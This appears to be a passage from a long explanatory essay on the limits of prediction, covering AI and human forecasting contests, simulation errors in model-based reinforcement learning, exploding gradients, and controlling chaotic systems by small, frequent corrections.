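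The evidence on real experts is weaker than one might infer from the calculation, because few states have acquired nuclear weapons since 1988 and single collapses, such as the Soviet Union's, moved many borders at once. Tetlock and colleagues tested how much the results depended on how events happened to turn out. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war before then.

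### AI forecasters draw level

AI systems have recently caught up with the best human forecasters on short-range questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, that is open to people and machines. In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the top two places and an AI came third, according to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. An AI then won the Cup for the first time that summer, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

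A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part in who wins. Metaculus makes a more careful comparison in its FutureEval series, which sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. The score is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities the two teams gave the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a team leads by about 20 points if it gave the actual outcome 61% and the other team gave it 50%.

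| Season | Professionals' lead over the bots, in points |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.3 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, puts the latest lead at 0.26 points on questions from May to August, which is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The teams may still differ in accuracy, since Metaculus's 95% confidence interval for the spring season runs from a professional lead of 4.9 points to a bot lead of 2.4. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

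All these questions looked only a few months ahead. Metaculus asked the spring season's questions between 7 January and 15 April about events due by the end of May, so no lead time reached five months. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The summer season also covered four months, and the current Cup on Metaculus runs from late August to 1 January. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* rightly objects that questions with such short lead times limit what anyone can conclude, though the company has an interest in the matter because it sells forecasts by superforecasters.

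Results from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, support the same conclusion. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters'. The comparison is indirect, because the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to adjust for differences in question difficulty. Lead times can be very short here too. A new system typically enters the preliminary ranking about ten days after submitting its forecasts, and the main ranking after 50.

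Much of language models' progress in forecasting may come from doing more research. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Research helps most when the relevant facts already exist, which is more often true of events next month than of events ten years away.

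### A limit of skill or a limit in the world

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They had in mind particularly teams of people with simple automated tools. Their reason was that such events have a high "irreducible error", due to randomness, and that people are already close to that limit. They left open how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. (A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.)

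The 2026 results are compatible with this prediction. The bot team has drawn level with the professional team but hasn't beaten it, though geopolitics was only one of many subjects in the tournament. The tie is weak evidence for the reason behind the prediction, because the bots went from 20 points behind to almost level in about a year and nobody knows whether they will keep gaining. If they stay level for several more seasons while the underlying models improve, it will look more likely that there is a limit to how predictable the events are. A clear and lasting lead for the bots would mean that people had not been close to that limit.

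The scores alone don't show how much of the error comes from the forecasters and how much from events being unpredictable. According to Harford, superforecasters scored 68.9 on ForecastBench's index and the best AI system 68.8, on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100 and answering 50% every time earns 50. His description fits an index of 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097. A forecaster could get that score by giving 68.9% to each correct answer in a world where every event was certain in advance, but it would also be the best possible score in a world where every event had true odds of 89 to 11.

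Checking calibration helps tell these cases apart, since events given 68.9% in the first world would happen every time. But it can't rule out missing information. Someone who knows only that it rains on 30% of August days can be perfectly calibrated and still predict rain much less accurately than a forecaster with a satellite picture.

Comparing forecasters is more informative, but only when one does better than the others. The superforecasters' success at forecasting 300 days ahead showed that ordinary participants forecasting 100 days ahead had not reached the limit of what can be predicted. When everyone scores about the same, they may have reached that limit, or they may all lack the same facts, as the teams in the Fragile Families Challenge did.

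If forecasting models are approaching a horizon, stronger models should have a smaller advantage over weaker ones at long lead times. This is hard to check so far because the systems that caught up with professionals did so only in 2026, and nobody can yet score their forecasts for 2030. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent* (2026), written with the forecasting company Mantic, presents 100,000 forecasts of large American companies' revenue and earnings in 2027. Those will become testable in about a year. A quicker test would ask older models of different strengths, whose training data ended several years ago, about the years since. Researchers would have to keep all later information out, and the strongest models of 2023 were much weaker than today's, but the test could at least show whether the gap between good and bad models narrows with lead time.

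Longer lead times also give established patterns more time to change. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters lean towards the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time". This advice is sound for most questions due within four months, but it works badly in a field that is changing fast. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year, and it did. One such miss doesn't show poor forecasting, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest a fault in the method.

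### Forecasts that change what they predict

Rain doesn't respond to a weather forecast, but people do respond to forecasts about people. Suppose a port authority publishes a probability f that the port will be congested next week, and shipping companies divert some of their vessels in response. If the true chance of congestion is then

p = 0.8 − 0.6f

a forecast of 80%, which would have been right if nobody had heard it, reduces the chance to 32%. The only forecast that stays correct after publication is 50%, where f = p. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that at least one such forecast exists whenever people's reaction varies smoothly with the forecast.

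Responses to a forecast aren't always smooth. If a government always steps in when the published risk of a bank failure passes 50%, and its help cuts the risk from 90% to 10%, every published number will be wrong. Panics can make more than one forecast accurate. If drivers fill their tanks as soon as a petrol shortage looks likely, forecasts of 5% and 95% may each turn out to be right if published, so whoever publishes the forecast partly decides how likely a shortage is. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who warns that forcing somebody to be in a particular place tomorrow is the surest way to predict where they will be.

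Financial markets react to forecasts fastest of all. If investors trust a forecast that a share will rise from 100 to 110 pounds next month, they will buy it today until the price is close to 110, so most of the predicted rise will happen before the month begins. A forecaster can profit from better information only until other people act on it. Harford reports that AI systems are no better or worse than the market at forecasting interest-rate decisions. *The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. Such a ceiling can arise because the price already contains what other forecasters know, and may have little to do with chance or chaos in the underlying events.

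Tournaments mostly avoid these effects, since few people change their behaviour because of a contestant's answer. Planners can't avoid them, because they ask for forecasts in order to act and need to know what would happen under each policy they might choose. Alexander writes that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, and that the systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but still ranked AI below top superforecasters on this task.

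Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a planner, for the same reason that a survey-based simulator can misjudge a policy. In Alexander's example, a party may be more likely to win an election because the economy is already bad, so the forecast "if they win, expect a recession" could be quite accurate without being a reason to vote against them.

Because nobody can replay the election, the institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on. By replaying from the same position many times, they can observe the distribution of outcomes and measure the decision's effect. They could also calculate p(1 − p), the best score possible for someone who sees only the saved position, and so work out how much of a forecaster's error at each lead time is due to lack of skill.

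## What planners and learning agents gain from long rollouts

Researchers can replay a saved game of Freeciv because the game is its own perfect simulator. If a planner had an equally good simulator of the real world, and only the starting state were uncertain, an ensemble of rollouts past the prediction horizon would return the system's long-run distribution. Such rollouts would help the planner choose between two plans only if the plans led to different long-run distributions.

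### Feedback from an ideal simulator

Take the farmer, who must decide a year ahead whether to book the combine for 12 or 13 August. Both dates are wet in 30% of years. If the farmer runs 50 rollouts for each date, the difference between the two shares of wet rollouts has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 0.09

After the first fifty rollouts, one date will often look several percentage points drier than the other, but choosing it is no better than tossing a coin. With 5,000 rollouts per date, the standard error falls to about one point and the two dates look about equally dry, so the rollouts give no reason to prefer either.

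Now suppose the farmer is choosing between two varieties of wheat. The late one has a wet harvest in 30% of years and the early one in 24%. The weather on any particular harvest day is as unpredictable as before, but the rollouts contain a real signal, and more of them sharpen it:

| Rollouts per variety | Standard error of the difference | Chance of choosing the better variety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 points | 53% |
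| 50 | 9 points | 75% |
| 500 | 3 points | 98% |
| 5,000 | 1 point | over 99.9% |

Planners often reduce this noise by running both plans from the same starting states, so that the effects of a lucky or unlucky start cancel out. But if a plan disturbs a chaotic system, as a new dam or tax would, the two rollouts in each pair drift apart, and past the horizon these effects no longer cancel. The planner then needs about as many rollouts as if the two plans had started from unrelated states.

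Long-run distributions also differ between closed-loop policies. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) studied Markov decision processes, where the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. In the simplest class, every policy has a long-run distribution that doesn't depend on the starting state. A planner can therefore rank policies by their long-run average reward, even once the starting state no longer matters.

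The rollouts must be long enough to show that average. Kearns and Singh call the number of steps needed the policy's "mixing time". In their example, a system gives no reward until it happens to jump to a second state, where it gives a reward at every step forever. If the chance of a jump is 1% per step, the average reward is only 4% of its eventual level over 10 steps, 37% over 100 steps and 90% over 1,000. A planner that stopped every rollout after 10 steps would badly undervalue the policy.

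### The simulation lemma

Real simulators are wrong about more than the starting state. Kearns and Singh proved a result, now known as the simulation lemma, about how accurate a simulator has to be. If every transition probability and payoff is close enough to its true value, a policy's expected return over T steps in the simulator is within ε of its real return. The permitted error in each probability is of the order of

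(ε / (N × T × G))²

where N is the number of states and G is the largest possible return. With G fixed, doubling the number of steps requires probabilities four times as accurate.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a clearer picture of how one-step errors accumulate. Suppose the simulator puts at most a share e of the probability in the wrong place at each step. After t steps, the simulated and real distributions still overlap by at least

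(1 − e)^t

For e = 1%, that is 90% after 10 steps and 37% after 100.

Planners usually discount later rewards by a factor γ per step, which gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. If the simulator's rewards are exact and lie between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's total value is at most

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e))

The original lemma is usually stated with the looser limit γe/(1 − γ)². For e = 1%, the two compare as follows:

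| Effective horizon | Largest error, usual form of the lemma | Largest error, Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 9% of the maximum value | 8% |
| 100 steps | 99% | 50% |
| 1,000 steps | 999% | 91% |

The usual form of the limit can exceed 100% because its proof counts the same misplaced probability repeatedly. Lobel and Parr's limit can't be improved, since they found a case that reaches it. In that case, the real system stays in a rewarding state forever, while the simulated one has a 1% chance per step of falling permanently into a worthless state. The loss from acting on the simulator's best plan can be twice the error in value, because the simulator may overrate that plan and underrate the plan that is actually best.

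That is the worst case. Many systems forget their past, and then they also forget the simulator's past errors. Let D be the share of probability in the wrong place, and suppose the system's own mixing removes at least a fraction c of it at every step. Then

D(t+1) ≤ (1 − c) × D(t) + e

so, from a correct start, D never exceeds e/c. With e = 1% and c = 20%, the simulated distribution is never more than 5% wrong, however long the rollout. This helps to explain how a model can lose track of the weather within weeks and still produce useful statistics for a simulated century. It doesn't work for systems with several long-run regimes.

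The lemma is of little use for a deterministic simulator whose every predicted state is slightly off, because two distinct states don't overlap at all. For such cases the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures distance instead. If each step adds an error ε and stretches existing errors by a factor L, the error after H steps is about

ε × (L^H − 1) / (L − 1)

If a simulator adds an error of ε = 0.001 at each step and existing error grows by a factor of L = 1.1 per step, the total error is 0.016 after 10 steps and 1.2 after 50. This is the exponential growth that a Lyapunov exponent measures, except that the simulator also keeps adding new errors.

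Planners can avoid the problem by skipping the rollout. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) compares simulating H steps and scoring the result with training a model to predict the score directly. The guarantee for the rollout weakens in proportion to H, while the guarantee for the direct prediction depends only on that model's error. But such a model has to learn from examples of final outcomes, which are scarce when a plan takes decades.

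### Why looking less far ahead can give a better plan

When long rollouts accumulate errors, a planner often does better by ignoring the distant future, even if the distant future matters. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* and explained it as a form of overfitting.

The discount factor that defines success can differ from the one the planner uses. A planner with γ = 0 always takes the action with the best immediate reward, so (ties aside) only one policy can be optimal, whatever the simulator's transition probabilities. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal for some set of probabilities. For ten states and two actions, the number eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With more candidates, the planner is more likely to choose a policy because of chance variation in the data.

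Their bound on the resulting loss has two parts. The part due to short-sightedness falls to zero as the planner's γ approaches the true γ, and the part due to overfitting grows with γ and shrinks as data accumulate. The best horizon is therefore usually intermediate, and it gets longer as the simulator improves.

Jiang and colleagues measured how the best discount factor γ for planning depends on the amount of data used to build the simulator. They used 1,000 random problems with ten states, two actions and a true γ of 0.99, which corresponds to an effective horizon of 100 steps, and estimated each simulator from 5 to 50 short trajectories. The average best γ rose with the amount of data but stayed below 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps. These tiny random problems probably exaggerate the effect, since they contain no long chains of actions that are rewarded only at the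 end.

In another experiment, they gave a planner an exact model of RockSample, a standard test problem, but limited it to 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 rollouts per decision. An intermediate depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of rollouts. Even a perfect simulator doesn't justify deep planning if the planner can't run enough rollouts to average out the noise.

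### Short rollouts from real states

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) shows how to use short rollouts for long tasks. The agent acts in the real environment and stores the states it visits. It then picks stored states at random, runs a "branched" rollout of k steps from each through a learned simulator, and trains its policy on the results. The starting states come from all stages of the task, so many short rollouts can cover a task of 1,000 steps. Each rollout ends after k steps, which limits how far simulation errors can grow.

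Taken literally, their first theoretical bound favoured k = 0, which means not using the simulator. They could justify k > 0 only after measuring the simulator's accuracy under new policies, which was much higher than they had assumed in the bound.

"When to Trust Your Model" tested different rollout lengths on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training, though single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. The learned simulator was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but these produced worse policies than shorter ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the method did as well after 300,000 environment steps as a strong method without a learned simulator did after 3 million.

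An agent that looks only a few steps ahead may neglect what comes later. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that, in the extreme case, a policy trained on branched rollouts ignores the future entirely. Janner and colleagues avoided this by adding a value function's estimate of later rewards. The value function is roughly to a planner what climatology is to a forecaster: it supplies an average for the period in which particular outcomes can't be predicted.

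For several years, the standard advice was to keep rollouts short. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that researchers kept them to fewer than about ten steps because of the simulation lemma's quadratic growth in error.

### Why gradients explode

A planner can adjust its actions with the gradient method used to fit GraphCast's starting states, instead of trying plans at random. In chaotic systems, this method works less well as rollouts get longer.

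Let s_t be the state at step t and θ a setting of the policy. The Jacobian J_t is the matrix of one-step sensitivities, whose entries state how much each part of s_t changes when a part of s_(t−1) changes slightly. By the chain rule, a change to θ that first acts at step k affects the state at step T by

J_T × J_(T−1) × … × J_(k+1) × ∂s_k/∂θ

If every Jacobian stretches a disturbance by 10%, the product grows 117-fold in 50 steps and about 4 × 10¹⁶-fold in 400.

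Past the horizon, the gradient still describes exactly how one rollout would respond to an infinitesimal change. But a change of one part in a billion can turn a good outcome into a bad one, and another change of that size can turn it back. The planner needs the gradient of the average outcome, and that average may change quite smoothly.

Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues named this problem "the curse of chaos" in *PIPPS* (2018). Their task was to swing a pole upright by pushing the cart beneath it, over 30 simulated decisions. They took 1,000 rollouts and moved the policy's settings gradually along a line. The gradients were well behaved at one end, but their variance was about 400,000 times larger at the other, so an accurate average there would have needed about 400 million rollouts. Yet two independent methods of measuring the slope both showed that the average score was smooth along the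 whole line.

In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in the Ant robot, disc packing and the training of learned optimisers. For Ant, the variance of the gradients grew exponentially with rollout length, even though the average score was smooth. Training with gradients through all 400 steps failed completely, even after an extensive search for workable settings. The growth also depended on the policy, and when they shrank the initial policy's parameters to a hundredth of their size, most one-step sensitivities were close to 1 and the gradients stayed manageable.

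### Remedies for exploding gradients

The simplest remedy is to ignore the Jacobians and compare outcomes. In its most basic form, a random-search method runs rollouts with the setting moved up and down by a distance h and computes

slope ≈ (score at θ + h − score at θ − h) / 2h

If scores lie between 0 and 1 and h = 0.1, no single estimate can exceed 5, however long the rollout. Averaging the estimates from 1,000 pairs of rollouts reduces the typical error to about 0.1 or less. If individual gradients are typically a million in size, averaging 1,000 of them still leaves an error of about 30,000.

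Parmas and colleagues used a related method, the likelihood-ratio gradient, which needs the scores of rollouts but not the derivatives of those scores. It was accurate with a few hundred rollouts. With moderate noise, it solved the pole task in 96% of experiments, compared with 74% for the ordinary gradient and 99% for a combination of the two. With very little noise, it solved the task in 57%, compared with 69% for the ordinary gradient, because nearly identical rollouts leave little to compare. Such methods also become less efficient as the number of settings grows, and modern policies can have millions.

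Truncation cuts the chain of Jacobians after a fixed number of steps. This biases the gradient, because it leaves out any effect that takes more steps to appear than the chain covers. In the Ant experiment, the robot learned only to lunge forward with short chains and learned nothing with long ones. It learned to walk with a narrow range of lengths in between.

A learned value function reduces this bias. The planner differentiates through a few steps and then adds the estimated value of the state it reaches, which accounts for distant rewards without differentiating through a long rollout. The planner then depends on the value function being accurate.

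Exact gradients still exploded in every run when *∇Mimic* (2026) trained simulated humanoid robots with an established gradient method. In one batch of 131,072 samples, a single gradient was 2.2 billion times the median, while most gradients hardly changed. The usual safeguard shrinks every gradient in the batch when their total is too large, which here would have reduced all the useful ones to almost nothing. Limiting each sample's gradient separately would make more sense.

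An exploding gradient doesn't prove that a system is chaotic, and not every collision makes gradients explode. The survey *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026) includes an experiment in which a simulated chain was thrown at a single wall, bounced once and flew off. The spread of its gradients then stopped growing.

### Longer rollouts in newer simulators

The advice to keep rollouts under ten steps depended on the simulators and methods of the time. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) replaced the fixed length with one that adapts to where the simulator is reliable. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) used rollouts of 64 to 512 steps.

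Their agents learn from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything in the real environment. In this situation, value functions tend to be far too optimistic about actions that the recordings don't contain. Ni and colleagues estimate the value of an action from H simulated rewards r plus the value Q of the state at the end:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H × Q

With γ = 0.99, the doubtful Q has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.13 after 200. Long rollouts therefore rely less on Q and more on simulated rewards, which helps as long as the simulator is more accurate than Q. To keep the simulated rewards accurate enough, Ni and colleagues train several simulators and stop a rollout when the simulators' predictions disagree too much.

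On 33 standard datasets, the method performed about as well as the leading cautious methods and set new records on seven. Versions with short rollouts failed because they overestimated values. The Hopper results are consistent with this because Janner and colleagues' agent kept collecting real data, which could correct its value function, and its rollouts ran to a set length whether or not the simulator was still reliable. Ni and colleagues tested the method only on benchmarks, not on physical robots.

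Other recent work reduces the number of predictions in the chain. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compared a simulator that takes small time steps with one that takes large ones. On recordings of real robots, small steps were more accurate up to one second ahead, and a single large step was more accurate beyond a second and a half. Pangu-Weather's 24-hour network has a similar advantage over its 1-hour network in longer forecasts.

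Better training also helps. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), longer simulated rollouts produced better robot policies throughout the range tested, while another simulator's images were severely corrupted by step 100 in all three examples from one set of tasks. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews such remedies and concludes that none eliminates compounding errors.

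All these methods address model error but do not change the intrinsic limit on prediction. Most of the tasks also tolerate small errors, because a walking robot's controller continually damps small disturbances.

### From the simulator to the real task

Agents trained in learned simulators now often do well outside them. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that practised entirely inside a learned simulator of the video game Minecraft. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the real game after learning only from recordings, and it used a hundredth as much data as an earlier OpenAI agent.

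Learned simulators have also improved physical robots. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), training with feedback from a learned simulator raised a robot's average success on four tasks from 43% to 75%. *WorldSample* (2026) added simulated experience to training on real robots and reached 82% success on five tasks, compared with 56% for a method without the simulator.

Some of the evidence is weaker. *HaWMPO* (2026) reports that the success rate on two tasks rose from 67.5% to 80%, but that is a rise from 27 to 32 successes in 40 trials, which could easily be chance. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compared two simulators under equal budgets. Success rates on four real tasks were 12 to 24 percentage points higher with the simulator that responded more faithfully to the robot's actions. Each result comes from 25 trials, so any one of these differences could be luck,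 but all four are in the same direction.

These are short tasks, such as stacking cups and packing boxes, and the robot sees the results of its movements as it works. They show that a policy can learn useful responses from imperfect rollouts, but they don't test whether a simulator can rank plans whose results take years to appear.

### How a planner finds its simulator's errors

A planner searches for the plan with the highest simulated score, and a plan can score highly because it is good or because the simulator overestimates how well it will work.

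Suppose many plans are equally good, and the simulator's errors about them are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. On average, the best-looking of 10 plans will be overrated by 1.5s, the best of 1,000 by 3.2s and the best of a million by 4.9s. More rollouts per plan helped with the two wheat varieties, but they don't help here because each rollout repeats the simulator's error. If the plans' true values instead vary as much as the errors do, half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. The result is worse if the simulator has a few very large errors, since a thorough search is likely to find them.

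Researchers call this model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026) describes it as a policy finding transitions that the simulator predicts wrongly and using them to earn high returns that don't carry over to the real environment. This doesn't require any knowledge that the simulator is wrong, because optimisation favours whatever behaviour scores well in simulation.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. A simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, such that

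real value of A > real value of B, but simulated value of B > simulated value of A

The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the planner can choose from a large set of policies, unless the simulator ranks every policy correctly or assigns them all the same value. The theorem doesn't show how much harm a reversal does, since A and B might be almost equally good. The paper therefore defines a looser standard that ignores small reversals, and derives a "safe horizon" within which a simulator meets that standard.

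Lobel and Parr's bound gives a rough idea of how short a safe horizon can be. If a simulator assigns 1% of the probability to the wrong next states at each step and the effective horizon is 10 steps, its estimate of a policy's value is off by at most about 8% of the maximum value. A policy that leads another by more than 17% of the maximum in the simulator must therefore also be better in the real environment. At 100 steps, the lead would have to be almost 100%, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. The bound describes the worst case, so some longer plans may still work.

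Learned robot simulators can make policies look more successful than they are. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline learned simulator showed robots completing tasks after grasps that had failed. According to the line fitted to its predictions, a policy with a true success rate of 10% would appear to succeed 18% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% would appear to succeed 91% of the time, so the errors raised the scores of bad policies more than those of good ones. *DreamTrue*'s own simulator removed most of this bias, although the "true" rates came from a physics simulation, not physical robots. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared two simulators with real robots and found that both made tasks look easier than they were.

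A simulator can still rank policies fairly well. Success rates predicted by *PlayWorld* (2026) correlated with real ones at 0.88 across a varied set of policies. But a simulator can predict success rates well and still get the causes of failure wrong. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested whether seven simulators reproduced how, when and under what conditions policies fail, and found substantial gaps in all three. None of these comparisons involved policies optimised against the simulator being tested, for which its predictions would probably be less accurate.

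Planners and learning agents don't always exploit errors in their models. Janner and colleagues found that simulated returns tended to be lower than real ones, which they attribute to short rollouts. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual returns on a balancing task, probably because its planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

Planners can also discard simulated experience from situations the simulator predicts poorly. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a strict filter discards useful experience and a loose one admits states the simulator can't predict. Experience that passes the filter still may not improve real results. The most direct check is to try each improved policy in the real environment and stop when the simulated score keeps rising but the real one doesn't. A ministry that sets carbon prices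 up to 2060 can't do this. It can test its chosen schedule in other simulators, but it won't notice any error they all share.

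## Steering chaotic systems by frequent correction

A planner who can observe a chaotic system and correct it along the way needs a good forecast only as far as the next correction, whereas a ministry that fixes its carbon prices up to 2060 has to get the whole plan right at the start. Chaos even helps the planner who can make corrections, because a small deliberate push grows just as a small error does. In *The control of chaos*, Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000) contrast this with systems that aren't chaotic, where changing the outcome generally takes pushes about as large as the system's own motion.

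### Holding a system near an unstable orbit

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to use this sensitivity. A chaotic attractor contains infinitely many periodic orbits, all of them unstable. A system placed exactly on one would repeat the same motion forever, but the slightest deviation grows. A system that wanders over the attractor also passes close to each of these orbits sooner or later. The method has five steps:

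1. Record the system running freely, and find some of its short periodic orbits in the data. This doesn't require the system's equations.
2. Choose the orbit with the best performance, such as the one on which a chemical reactor yields the most product.
3. Measure how fast deviations from that orbit grow, and how the orbit shifts when a control setting, such as a valve, changes slightly.
4. Wait until the system passes close to the orbit.
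5. Adjust the setting so that the system's own motion will carry it towards the orbit, and repeat the adjustment on every pass.

Boccaletti and colleagues illustrate the method with the logistic map, a one-line chaotic system:

x_(n+1) = r x_n (1 − x_n)

At r = 3.8, x jumps irregularly between about 0.18 and 0.95. The simplest unstable orbit is the single value x* = 1 − 1/r = 0.737, which the equation maps to itself. Near x*, each step multiplies a deviation by −1.8, while a small change Δr in the setting moves the next value by 0.194 Δr. The change that cancels the next deviation is therefore

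Δr = (1.8 / 0.194) × (x_n − x*) ≈ 9.3 × (x_n − x*)

If x is 0.01 too high, the operator raises r by 0.093, or about 2.4%. The next value misses x* by less than 0.001 instead of 0.018, and the next adjustment to r is under 0.01. Without adjustment, x would wander over the whole attractor again within about seven steps. The operator could also end the chaos by cutting r from 3.8 to 2, but that would reduce it by almost half.

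The smaller the permitted pushes, the longer the operator must wait. In this example, halving the largest permitted change in r doubles the average time before x comes close enough to x*. Ott and colleagues derived a formula for systems with two variables and tested it on the Hénon map, a standard example. With their settings, the formula implies that reducing the permitted push tenfold makes the wait about 15 times as long, and their simulations agreed fairly well with it. Noise adds further waits because it occasionally knocks the system away from the orbit, and the operator then has to wait for it to return.

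Experimenters have since used the method on lasers, vibrating mechanical systems, chemical reactions and heart tissue (Ott, 2006, *Controlling Chaos*, Scholarpedia). These systems have few important variables, so they return near a chosen orbit reasonably often. But Lorenz found no really close pairs of days in the weather records, so an operator who waited for the whole global atmosphere to approach a chosen orbit might wait forever.

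### Aiming at a distant target

An operator who doesn't want to wait can push the system towards the place where it's needed. This is called targeting, and Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1990), in *Using chaos to direct trajectories to targets*, showed that a small, well-chosen change to one setting can be enough. As a rough guide, a push of size δ can move the system by a distance Δ after a time

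T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The logarithmic law for errors also applies to pushes, so a push a thousandth as large as the attractor takes about seven Lyapunov times to make a difference as large as the attractor. Targeting a state with such pushes can be far quicker than waiting for the system to approach it. In one case in *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992), targeting took about 10 units of time to reach a state that the system would typically take ten billion units to approach by itself. In *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories* (1992), Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues reported the first laboratory demonstration of targeting.

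Any error in the measured starting state grows as fast as the effect of the push. If the error is a tenth as large as the push, the system will miss its target by roughly a tenth of the distance the push has moved it. If the error is as large as the push, a single push is little better than a random one. An operator with imperfect measurements therefore has to correct the system's course along the way.

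The best-known case is ISEE-3, a spacecraft NASA launched in 1978 to orbit a point between the Earth and the Sun. In 1982, mission planners began looking for a cheap way to visit Comet Giacobini–Zinner, which was due in 1985. ISEE-3 was already in space with a little fuel left, so they designed a complicated route for it that used the gravity of the Earth and Moon. According to HyperPhysics' *Comet Giacobini-Zinner*, the spacecraft made 37 engine manoeuvres and five lunar flybys in eighteen months. On the last flyby, in December 1983, it passed within 120 km of the Moon's surface. In The Christian Science Monitor's *NASA craft to rendezvous with a comet*, the NASA scientist Tycho von Rosenvinge likened the precision required to "jumping off a high platform into six feet of water". In September 1985, ISEE-3 became the first spacecraft to visit a comet.

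Ott argues that the mission depended on the chaotic motion of a spacecraft near the Earth and Moon. That seems right, though the flybys provided much of the change in speed, and controllers used the engines mainly to choose the next flyby. The mission also relied on frequent correction as well as foresight, with thirty-seven manoeuvres in eighteen months, or about one every two weeks.

### The interval between corrections

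Suppose a planner measures the state with an error δ, removes the deviation that the measurement reveals, and does the same again after a time τ. Just before the next correction, the remaining deviation has grown to about δe^(λτ). If the planner can tolerate a deviation of Δ, the plan works as long as

δe^(λτ) < Δ

The length of the plan doesn't appear in this condition. For a system whose errors double every day, a one-year plan needs the following accuracy:

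| Time between corrections | Largest measurement error, as a share of the tolerance |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 1/2 |
| 5 days | 1/32 |
| 10 days | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30 days | about 1 in a billion |
| No correction all year | about 1 in 10¹¹⁰ |

For a plan that lasts a century, the first four rows stay the same. Frequent corrections also need less force, because each push cancels a smaller deviation. The simulator's errors accumulate only between corrections, which is one reason robots trained on imperfect rollouts can still work.

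The planner in the first row can predict where the system will be in a year, because the corrections will keep it there, but can't predict which corrections it will need. If the measurements stop, the forecast soon fails.

### How much a planner must observe

Control theorists have worked out how much information such corrections require. Suppose a planner knows only that a deviation lies somewhere in an interval of width W, and that deviations grow by a factor a at each step. By the next step, the interval is aW wide. A push moves the whole interval without making it any narrower. Only an observation can narrow it, and a message of R bits can distinguish 2^R parts of the interval, which leaves a width of

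aW / 2^R

If R is less than log₂ a, the uncertainty grows without limit. When several independent deviations grow, the planner has to follow all of them, so

R > log₂|a₁| + log₂|a₂| + …, for every growth factor above 1

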